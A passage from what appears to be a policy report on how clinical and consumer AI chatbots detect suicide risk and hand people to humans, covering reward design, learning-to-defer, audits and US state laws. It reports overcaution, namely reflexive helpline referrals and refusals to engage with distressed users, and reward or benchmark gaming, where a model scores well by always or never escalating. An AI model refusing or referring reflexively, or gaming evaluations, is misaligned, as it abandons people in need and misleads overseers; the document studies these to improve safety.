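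Simulated patients let a model make mistakes without hurting anyone, and the gains carried over to two patient simulators not used in training. That is encouraging, but the Oxford study described earlier found that chatbots did much better with simulated patients than with real people. The reward also came only at the end of the conversation and applied equally to every reply. If the model waited six turns too long to offer a handoff to a human, the reward didn't show which turn it should have acted on.

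*DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) rewarded timing directly. It trained a model to follow emergency medical conversations and name a diagnosis once it had enough evidence. Here, "defer" means waiting for more evidence, not passing the case to a human. The model lost points if it named a diagnosis too early, even a correct one. After that point, the penalty for delay grew the longer the model took to give a correct diagnosis, and was largest if it never gave one. On 60 transcribed emergency simulations, the model's first diagnosis was correct 76.7% of the time.

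A reward for handoffs could also penalize both acting too early and waiting too long, but it would need different weights from *DoC*, which penalizes a wrong diagnosis more than silence. In a possible suicidal crisis, silence is usually the worse mistake, and asking a direct question too early does very little harm.

### Learning to defer

A separate line of research, called learning to defer, trains a model to choose between answering and passing the case to a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out a loss function, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. With a cost for each deferral, it is:

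L = average of [ 1(h ≠ y) × (1 − r) + (1(m ≠ y) + c) × r ]

Here *y* is the right answer, *h* is the model's answer and *m* is the human's. The term *r* is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers, and *c* is the cost of asking the human. The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in parentheses is true and 0 when it is false. The model therefore pays for its own mistakes when it answers, and for the human's mistakes plus *c* when it defers. It should defer when:

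chance that the AI is wrong > chance that the human is wrong + *c*

This resembles the threshold formula for handoffs but also accounts for the human's mistakes. Suppose a clinic's AI has to decide how soon the sender of a message needs to be seen. The penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.05 for using a few minutes of a clinician's time.

| Message | AI's chance of error | Clinician's chance of error | *c* | Loss if the AI answers | Loss if it defers | Better choice |
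|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A routine request | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | Answer |
| "My family would do better without me" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Defer |
| The same remark, when the clinician is busy | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Answer |
| The same remark, when the clinician is exhausted | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.33 | Answer |

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer and train the model to choose among all of them. Learning to answer and to defer together helps when a model is too simple to do well on every case, because it can specialize in the cases that humans get wrong and defer on the rest.

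If a clinical AI leaves crises to clinicians during training, it may never learn to handle them well, which could be dangerous when no clinician is available. Developers should train it both to respond well to every crisis disclosure and to hand the conversation to a human.

The method also assumes a human is available. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most of this research involves one model and one human, with a rule learned in advance from past decisions. Staff can take only so many cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that balancing their work over a month is different from balancing it each day. A clinic with enough counselors for an average week may still have none free at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

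Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, describe a system that accepts more of the AI's answers as the queue for human review grows, because each waiting case counts against deferring another. They tested it on exam questions, where this makes sense. But if a student plans to kill herself tonight, the AI should respond to a full queue by paging someone else, and never by handling the conversation alone.

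They also describe a problem with learning from staff decisions. The system gets feedback on the AI's accuracy only when a human reviews the case. If it becomes wrongly confident in the AI's handling of one kind of message, it stops sending those messages for review and gets no evidence of the mistake. Their algorithm guards against this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy until humans have reviewed enough cases.

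Training also needs to account for how often the human is wrong. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. Mozannar and Sontag's method learns from samples of the expert's past decisions, but an expert's accuracy can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop where the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system tracks an expert's recent accuracy and defers less when it drops, but they tested it with simulated experts.

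Accuracy is much harder to track for crisis disclosures. A later test can show whether a radiologist missed a tumor, but if a patient is alive a week after a counselor called, nobody can tell whether the call was needed. The loss function also counts only whether the human's answer is right and leaves out the clinician's ability to act. The last row of the table, where the clinician is exhausted, favors the AI by 0.03, but that clinician could still send someone to the patient's door.

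### Giving the model a protocol

Some of this judgment can come from instructions rather than training. *Risk and Refusal* tested eight models on three sets of social media posts about suicide and self-harm. The prompt included labels describing the signs of suicide risk or self-harm in the post, a response protocol developed with clinicians, both, or neither. An LLM judge checked each reply for 29 problems, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving false information.

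The results below are for posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts.

| Model | Neither | Labels only | Protocol only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

*Share of replies with at least one problem.*

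On these posts, the labels alone made replies significantly worse for four of the eight models and better for none. Llama-3.1-8B refused to engage in 1.2% of replies, down from 12.9%, but more of its replies had problems. On the other two sets of posts, the labels helped some models and hurt others. Gemma-3-27B gave much more false information, including irrelevant support services.

The prompt's wording may explain part of this. For the Reddit posts, it told the model not to mention the labels explicitly. This may have led some models to avoid the subject of suicide, which the judge could then count as ignoring the person's distress.

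The protocol alone significantly reduced problems in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the protocol with labels did so in all 24. The protocol also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. Phi-4-mini's refusal rate on the Reddit posts fell from 21.5% to 10.7% with the protocol and to 0.7% with the protocol and labels. The study also found that a general internal mechanism for refusing harmful requests contributes to these refusals, but suppressing it did not reliably make replies safer.

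Unlike a label, the protocol specifies how the model should respond. In a crisis, the reply should express concern, say when to call 911, give the 988 number, encourage the person to contact someone who can be with them, and ask whether they are safe now, in under about 150 words. A hospital could add similar instructions to its tool without retraining it. But the study used single posts, so it didn't test whether a model still follows the protocol after 40 messages about something else.

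The protocol also puts anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts in the crisis group, so the man with the job application would get the same kind of short reply as the student with a plan for tonight. The study couldn't show whether the protocol makes a model escalate too readily in ordinary conversations, because all the posts were about suicide or self-harm.

### Remembering earlier warnings

A well-trained model can still miss a crisis if the warning came in another conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a woman wrote last week that she had thought about suicide and today asks in a new chat for help giving away her belongings, the note could prompt ChatGPT to ask how she is before it helps.

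OpenAI reported that, in its own tests of difficult suicide and self-harm cases, safe replies increased by 39% when the danger emerged across several conversations. They increased by 50% in long single conversations, where the model also learned to make better use of earlier messages. The announcement gives no starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

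The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note can affect every conversation that uses it. If a user describes her brother's suicide attempt and it is recorded in a note as her own, ChatGPT may question her about it for as long as the note lasts.

In its announcement, OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a "limited time" but doesn't say how long, or whether users can read, correct or delete them. People who confide in a chatbot because they think it keeps no record may stop if they learn that it does. But someone who mentioned suicide last night has good reason to want the chatbot to take that into account today. OpenAI should tell users when it creates a note, show them the note and give its expiry date.

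Business customers can already get stricter data retention terms. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a safety system meant to detect risks that emerge across several interactions while honoring the company's promise to eligible customers not to keep their prompts or replies. If the system works, OpenAI should explain why it couldn't offer something similar to people who disclose suicidal thoughts.

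### How a reward can teach the wrong habit

A model can score well without any escalation judgment if most training cases call for the same decision. Suppose the reward gives one point for each correct decision about whether to hand over. The table compares a model that always hands over, a model that never does, and a model that is right for 90% of people who need a human and 90% of people who don't.

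| Model | 100 crisis disclosures | 1,000 ordinary conversations, including 2 crises | 100 pairs, one crisis in each, both decisions must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hands over | 100% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Never hands over | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Right 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The last figure assumes that mistakes within a pair are independent. A developer who trains only on crisis disclosures rewards reflexive referral, in which the model gives a helpline number at any mention of sadness. A developer who relies on users' ratings of ordinary conversations may get a model that rarely refers anyone, because most people who see a helpline number don't need it and some will rate the reply lower. The third model is the only one with any judgment, but it ranks second on both unpaired tests.

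Automatically referring users elsewhere does harm even when the phone number is correct. A user quoted in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) felt awful the first time a chatbot refused to continue, and came to recognize "boilerplate language" in replies that seemed to carry on the conversation. Users preferred replies that attributed a refusal to the system's limits rather than to the person, and they wanted the chatbot to stay present.

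Paired cases can expose a model that always escalates or never does. The two cases in each pair use nearly the same words but call for different decisions, so a model can't get both right by always choosing the same one.

| Shared opening | First version | Second version | What the model must do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My husband died in March. I just want to be with him again." | "I don't mean I'd hurt myself. I miss him at breakfast." | "I've written to the children. I won't be here for his birthday." | Comfort her and ask who is around her; or ask directly about suicide and bring in a human at once |
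| "I'm not having any more chemo." | "We've talked about it for months. I want to be at home this spring." | "My wife left on Sunday. Nobody would notice if I died." | Tell the cancer team; or ask directly about suicide and get someone trained in suicide risk |

In the grief pair, only the second woman clearly needs an urgent handoff. In the chemotherapy pair, both patients need a human, so the pair tests whether the model chooses the right person and the right urgency. A model that sends the first patient to a crisis line has made a mistake even though it escalated. The reward should score urgency and recipient separately.

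Some pairs of training messages should lead to the same decision. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when researchers added normal blood test results to a message about suicidal thoughts. A developer could train a model on both versions of such a message and reward it only if it responds to the danger in both.

Parts of this approach have precedents. CaRT, a method from Ge and colleagues, trains a model on matched cases with and without enough information, so that it learns when to stop gathering evidence. The rubric in *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) covers messages that involve no crisis. It gives the lowest mark to a reply that wrongly assumes a crisis and alarms the person, and the highest to one that meets the person's needs without overreacting. Neither project trained a model to tell grief or refusal of treatment from suicidality, so it remains to be shown that training on matched pairs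 would improve handoffs.

Clinicians would have to write the pairs carefully. If every suicidal version mentions a letter to the children, the model may learn to look for letters and page a clinician when a woman in hospice asks for help writing to her grandchildren. Each pair needs several rewordings, and the developer should keep some pairs out of training to test whether the model has learned the distinction or only the phrases. At least two clinicians should decide independently what each version calls for. If they can't agree that one person needs a human tonight and the other doesn't, training shouldn't reward either answer and should instead teach the model to ask another question.

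## How can escalation judgment be audited?

A model that learned in training to tell grief from suicidality may still fail with real patients, so its judgment needs to be audited. Testers can run invented conversations before release, clinicians can review real ones afterward, and researchers can find out what happened to the people involved. Most published audits use invented conversations, which are cheap and put nobody at risk but provide the least evidence about whether a person in danger reached help.

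### VERA-MH, a test with simulated users

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test of how safely a chatbot responds to suicide risk. One language model plays the user, a second judges the conversation, and software adds up the ratings.

The simulated users are based on 100 written profiles, with details such as age, money worries, past suicidal thoughts and how openly the person talks about them. Thirty profiles have a high risk of suicide, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 none. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per profile, each up to 30 turns long. The first simulated users wrote long paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then instructed the simulated users to end a conversation if they were getting nothing useful from it, and many then ended in apparent frustration, which is probably more realistic.

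The rubric assesses whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks clearly about it, guides the person to human care, talks supportively, and respects the limits of an AI. The judge gives each of these five areas one of four ratings: "best practice", a middle rating for replies that are flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone, "high potential for harm", or "not relevant" if the area doesn't apply to the conversation. To choose a rating, the judge answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions, starting with the most serious failures. The first failure it finds determines the rating for that area, so a warm tone can't make up for a missing crisis number.

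The result is a table of 20 percentages instead of a single score. Apart from the "not relevant" figures, each is:

share with a rating = conversations given that rating ÷ conversations where that part of the rubric is relevant

If 20 of 200 conversations contain no risk and the judge rates 45 of the rest "high potential for harm", the figure is 45 ÷ 180, or 25%. Testing one model costs about $220, so a company could afford to repeat the test after every update.

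### Do clinicians agree with the judge?

The validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, used an earlier version of the test with only ten profiles. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, with three clinicians rating each conversation. All three gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (α), which allows for luck as κ does but works with any number of raters:

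α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The clinicians' ratings differed in 229 of 1,350 pairwise comparisons, or 17%. If the clinicians had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, about 72% of pairs would have differed. This gives an α of about 0.76, close to the study's reported 0.77. Agreement with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81 for the main LLM judge and between 0.77 and 0.82 for three other judges.

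Those figures are good for this field, but some of the disagreements were serious. In more than a quarter of the 229 pairs that differed, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". The LLM judges flagged only 77% to 85% of the cases that most clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. If clinicians would find such failures in 10% of conversations, a judge that flags 80% of those failures would report a rate of 8%, plus any false alarms.

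The test is weakest for people who only hint at suicidal thoughts. The judge and the clinicians agreed less when the user disclosed less, although these comparisons involved few conversations. The simulated users also often disclosed more or less than their profiles specified. Clinicians' ratings of the users' openness matched the profile only 36.5% of the time, though most mismatches were one level off. A good score is limited evidence about how a chatbot would treat the man with the job application.

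In half of the 90 conversations, the main judge found that the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. This result deserves attention despite the test's flaws.

The validation study's ten authors all work for Spring Health, the mental-health company whose outreach calls are mentioned above, and hold equity in it. The six clinicians are also employees. Spring Health could benefit if its test became the standard or if general chatbots looked unsafe, and clinicians who share an employer may agree with each other more than clinicians elsewhere would. The company has published the code, conversations and ratings, so outsiders can check the work.

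Publishing the profiles also lets a developer train a model to do well on them. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a company could run the test several ways and report the best result. An independent auditor should run the test and keep some profiles secret.

VERA-MH examines only the text of the chatbot's replies. It doesn't cover banners on the screen or anything that happens outside the conversation, so a hospital's tool that promised to page a nurse and never did could still score well. The test is also available only in English, and the version in the validation study had no users under 18.

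### The model and the app can behave differently

VERA-MH sends its messages through the developer interface (API), as did *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the audit of 810 simulated conversations described earlier. Most people use an app instead, which may add its own instructions, memory and filters.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. The team, mostly at Princeton University, tested how ChatGPT responds to delusions and conspiracy theories, using 14 opening messages and another model to play the user for 20 turns. For the app, research assistants pasted each message into ChatGPT by hand. Two assistants graded every reply for helpful behaviors, such as referring the user to outside help, and harmful ones, such as treating a delusion as true.

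ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the developers' interface, where it also showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior. ChatGPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app, but the difference was much smaller.

Behavior also changed over time. In an August 2025 test through the developers' interface, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior. When Kirgis and colleagues tested a model with the same name through the same interface in October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

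The study covered only 56 conversations, none of which began with a suicidal disclosure, and the graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviors). The figure of 40 may also be high because ChatGPT-4o made very few referrals through the developers' interface. Transluce tested newer models and found that, apart from their banners, the apps were not generally safer. This finding fits the ChatGPT-5 result better than the ChatGPT-4o one.

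Even so, a benchmark score describes one model, accessed through one interface, on one date. A company that quotes a VERA-MH score for its app should say whether anyone tested the app itself, because the app may be more or less safe than the model tested. OpenAI's app, for example, can switch a sensitive conversation to a different model, and researchers cannot test this switching at scale through the developers' interface. Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer an automated interface that behaves like the app. Until then, auditors can run a smaller set of conversations in the app by hand and repeat them after updates.

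Averages can also hide differences in timing. In the app, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to help about equally often. But ChatGPT-4o made most of its referrals near the start and fewer as the conversation went on, while ChatGPT-5 made more. An audit should therefore report when the AI refers users to help as well as how often.

### Reviewing real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with the mental-health app Ash, from users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the six authors, including Stamatis, work for Slingshot AI, which makes the app.

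Ash has two safeguards. The model that talks to the user can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and shows a banner if it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. For the audit, an LLM judge checked every conversation four times. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

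| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags needed from the judge's four checks | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists found a risk of suicide or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The three misses involved self-harm without any mention of suicide. One user typed only an abbreviation, in the last message. In another conversation, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no number. In the third, Ash helped the user calm down, and the user later left a grateful comment.

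Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. However, the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those 800. Excluding those 264 conversations, the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%, assuming that the classifier's 456 flags were all correct. On the same assumption, the classifier missed 80 of the 536 (15%), and Ash's replies made up for 77 of those misses. This is good evidence for having two separate safeguards.

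Real conversations also contain details that a test writer is unlikely to invent. One user used shapes and colors as a private code for self-harm and levels of danger. The classifier missed messages written only in the code, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

The main limitation is that nobody read the 19,200 conversations the judge did not flag, so the audit could not find any kind of hint that the judge and both safeguards all missed. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their failure rate a lower bound. The zero for December is also less impressive than it looks, because the judge had to flag a conversation three times before a psychologist would see it.

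The audit counted a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources, so it can't show whether anyone used them. It also did not measure false alarms. In a separate test, Ash directly answered only about 5% of the lowest-risk questions about suicide, such as which US state has the highest rate, while GPT-5 answered all of them. That caution may suit a mental-health app, but it is a reason to check how often Ash mistakes an ordinary question for a crisis.

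### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose auditors examine 300 true crises and find that the AI missed none. The miss rate could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If the AI misses a proportion *m* of crises, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent cases is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. The highest miss rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

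(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 1%

If an audit finds no missed cases, the upper limit on the true miss rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of cases tested. A perfect result in VERA-MH's 180 conversations with simulated at-risk users would therefore rule out only miss rates above about 1.7%, and only for users like the simulated ones. A 1% miss rate would still mean missing 18,000 of the 1.8 million people a week who might show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to ChatGPT.

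Finding 300 true crises is harder than checking them. If 0.15% of users have a crisis in a given week, auditors who sample at random need to read about 200,000 user-weeks (300 ÷ 0.0015) to find that many, where a user-week is everything one person writes in a week. At five minutes each, that takes nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one clinician.

Reading only flagged conversations is much faster but leaves out the crises the detector missed. In those 200,000 user-weeks, the imaginary detector from the first section would flag 2,267, including 270 of the 300 crises. The other 30 crises would be among the 197,733 unflagged user-weeks. A clinician who read 10,000 unflagged user-weeks at random would expect to find only one or two of them.

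The Ash audit left open how many of the 19,200 unflagged conversations contained risk, and the same arithmetic can put an upper limit on that number. If psychologists had read 300 of them and found no risk, as many as 1% of the 19,200, or about 190, could still have contained some. That would be many compared with the 536 known cases. If they had read 3,000 and found no risk, the limit would have been about 19.

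Auditors can save time by choosing unflagged conversations that are more likely to contain a crisis, such as those that scored just below the detector's threshold or that a different detector flagged. They need to record each conversation's chance of selection so that they can weight the results correctly. They should also read some unflagged conversations at random, in case both detectors miss the same kinds of crisis.

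Comparing groups takes far more data. To show a miss rate below 1% in each of ten languages, auditors would need data on 300 crises per language, or about two million user-weeks in total if crises were equally common in all ten.

### Finding out what happened to people

A transcript can't show whether a person reached help. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' tests, the simulated user kept typing to ChatGPT-5 while saying they were calling 988, then in an ambulance, and finally at the hospital. ChatGPT-5 responded positively. A real user could also claim to have called someone just to end the discussion.

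*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) is a rare study that starts with real outcomes. It examines the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, including 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts. Researchers can use logs like these to see how a conversation went wrong, but not to estimate how often this happens, because the study selected people who had already reported harm.

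Researchers seldom link conversations to outcomes because different organizations hold the information. The chatbot company has the conversation but may know the user only by an email address. A crisis line may never learn the caller's name. A hospital knows whom it treated for self-harm, and a government office records deaths, sometimes months later. Privacy laws limit what each can share, and a company facing lawsuits has little incentive to look for evidence against itself.

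Researchers could link these records without exchanging names or transcripts. Users would have to agree in advance, preferably while calm, and be able to withdraw. The company and the health service would use the same secret key to turn each person's name and date of birth into a code. An independent center without the key would match the codes.

The company would send the center only the date, the kind of danger and what the AI did. The health service would report only whether the person saw a clinician, received treatment for self-harm or died within a set period. The center would publish totals and leave out any group so small that someone in it could be identified. The totals would still miss people who refused to take part or gave a false name.

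Linking conversations to health records could reveal misses that no detector would find, such as cases where someone needed hospital treatment for self-harm within a week of a conversation in which the AI never suggested a human. Clinicians could then read those conversations if the person had agreed. But the person may have given no sign of risk, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the AI missed anything. People who do well after a handoff might also have done well without it.

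Showing that a better handoff improves outcomes would take a large trial. Suppose 2% of people who disclose suicidal thoughts receive hospital treatment for self-harm within three months, and a better handoff would reduce that to 1.5%. Researchers would need about 10,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single clinic can't run that trial, but it can check its own records and ask patients the next day whether they spoke to anyone.

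### A minimum audit record

Every company or hospital that runs a clinical AI should keep the same basic record, whatever the law requires it to report.

| What to record | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Misses | People who needed a human but got no offer of one, including those found by reading a sample of unflagged conversations |
| Needless handoffs | Handoffs that the receiving clinician or the patient considered unnecessary, with police visits counted separately from helpline numbers |
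| Time to a human | Minutes from the first clear sign of need until a human spoke or wrote to the person, including the slowest cases |
| Completed contacts | The share of people offered a human who actually reached one |
| Language and age | All of the above for each group, with the number of cases |
| Bad news | Whether the AI explained the result correctly, and whether someone called when the AI said they would |
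| End-of-life decisions | Whether the patient's or surrogate's words reached the clinician before the decision, and whether the AI recommended a choice |

An audit should measure the time until somebody reaches the patient, whereas Cerebral's figures stop when a specialist reviews the message. The record should also include people whom nobody reached, because leaving them out would make a slow service look fast.

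A hospital that handled 12 crises in a year and missed none has shown only that its miss rate is probably below 22%. Hospitals that use the same tool should therefore combine their records to estimate the miss rate more precisely.

Bad-news and end-of-life conversations need their own tests, and few exist. VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, and DistressBench's judge panel has been checked only against clinicians' verdicts on conversations about distress. Oncologists and palliative care doctors could adapt the VERA-MH method by writing profiles of people like the woman with the biopsy report. The judge would then answer questions such as "Did the AI give a survival figure that she hadn't asked for?" Until such tests exist, a hospital with only a few dozen of these conversations a month could have a clinician read all of them.

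### Earning independence in stages

Utah's trials of AI prescribing suggest how a clinical AI could be given more independence. The state suspends certain licensing rules for a company for 12 months and watches the results. In one pilot, an AI from the company Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must pass the patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidality or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a clinician. Physician review becomes lighter as the AI builds a record.

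| Stage | Physician review | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Over 98% |
| Next 1,000 requests | Afterward | Over 99% |
| Later requests | A random sample each month | None stated |

Legion must also send the state monthly reports on renewals, agreement with physicians, complaints and harm to patients.

Other Utah pilots follow a similar pattern. Doctronic's AI renews common medications, and a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then about 10% at random, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Nolla Health's AI writes new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly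 sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm and allows it to share anonymized data with state-vetted outside auditors.

In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter strongly recommending that the Doctronic pilot be suspended (law firm HLB, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state approved Nolla's pilot that autumn.

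Legion's thresholds would be too weak for judging handoffs, because overall agreement can hide errors in the cases that matter most. If four of the first 250 patients were suicidal and the AI missed all four but got everything else right, it would agree with physicians 98.4% of the time and pass. The time limit is also a problem. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If that means eight-hour working days, a patient could wait three working days.

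A hospital could adapt the stages by counting true crises instead of all conversations. At first, while the patient was still there, a clinician would check every conversation with a possible sign of danger, including those the AI did not hand off. After 300 true crises with no misses, clinicians could review the AI's decisions later the same day, and eventually read only a random sample and every complaint. A hospital that saw five crises a week would take more than a year to reach 300, which is another reason to combine records.

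The AI should earn independence separately for each kind of decision. An unnecessary page to a nurse does little harm, so the AI could page nurses without approval from the first day. It should never decide alone that a suicidal person needs no further help, however good its record. Because ChatGPT-5's behavior reversed within two months, the tool should return to an earlier stage after any model update until clinicians have checked it again.

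## What do law and regulators require?

In the United States, laws on chatbots and suicide mostly require companies to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis line. Companies usually don't have to bring in a human or find out whether the user got through. Legislators wrote most of these laws with companion apps in mind, so many of them may not cover the tools that hospitals and clinics run.

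### A duty to refer

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company may offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The company must refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, and publish the protocol's details on its website. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

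From July 2027, companies must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. The referral count will be hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many crises an app missed or how many referrals were unnecessary. An app that received 10,000 crisis disclosures and missed 1,000 would report 9,000 referrals, as would one that received 30,000 and missed 21,000. An app could also reach that total by showing the hotline number to users who weren't in crisis. SB 243 limits the report to the listed items, so a company couldn't include its miss rate.

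New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements*, requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including a referral to a service such as 988. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, companies don't have to report anything to the state, but the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation.

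### Companion apps, general chatbots and hospital tools

California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. A general chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could qualify even if its maker never markets it as a companion. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or business operations.

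New York's definition, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

The man with the job application would probably have a stronger claim to a referral in California than in New York, where the company could argue that its chatbot is a productivity tool that never asks about feelings unprompted. This possible defense gives the company a small legal reason not to have the chatbot check on him the next day.

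A hospital tool that only explains results and books appointments probably falls outside both laws. Some states have broader definitions. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any conversational AI service that is open to the general public and mainly simulates human conversation. These definitions are more likely to cover general chatbots and consumer health products, but a tool available only to a hospital's patients might still fall outside them.

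### Beyond a phone number

Twelve states had companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, and all of them require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Under Oregon's law, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number, the company must use clinical best practices to decide what "additional intervention" to make.

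Oregon's approach comes closest to requiring a handoff, because the company's job continues after the referral. But an "additional intervention" could be a counselor or just a larger banner. At a minimum, the chatbot should ask what is stopping the person from making contact. Oregon's law and a similar one in Washington take effect on January 1, 2027 (Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026)). Oregon users will be able to sue for $1,000 per violation (Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026)).

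California has added stricter rules for children. Starting in July 2027, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires a company to assess the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. Independent auditors must check that the company complies, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. According to the official summary published by CalMatters (2026), the attorney general can obtain an audit report for cause but must keep it confidential, so parents can't use these reports to compare products. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf.

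New York has also passed a law on chatbots for minors. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law, signed in October 2026, bans 12 categories of unsafe features, including designs that encourage self-harm.

### Limits on AI therapy

Another group of laws restricts who may provide therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. Licensed professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states."

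The act imposes no duty to respond to crises and makes no exception for emergencies. It counts empathy or reassurance offered to a distressed person in a clinical setting as therapeutic communication. An Illinois therapist might therefore break the law by using an AI to ask a suicidal client about her plans and keep her company until a counselor arrives. Using a detector like Cerebral's might also break the law, since suicidal intent is arguably a mental state. But the exemption for self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy might protect a general chatbot with no clinician involved.

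The Illinois law rightly stops companies from selling software as a substitute for a qualified therapist. But the state should let a provider's AI detect a crisis and talk to the person while it brings in a human. Otherwise the law could discourage warm handoffs by the organizations best able to make them.

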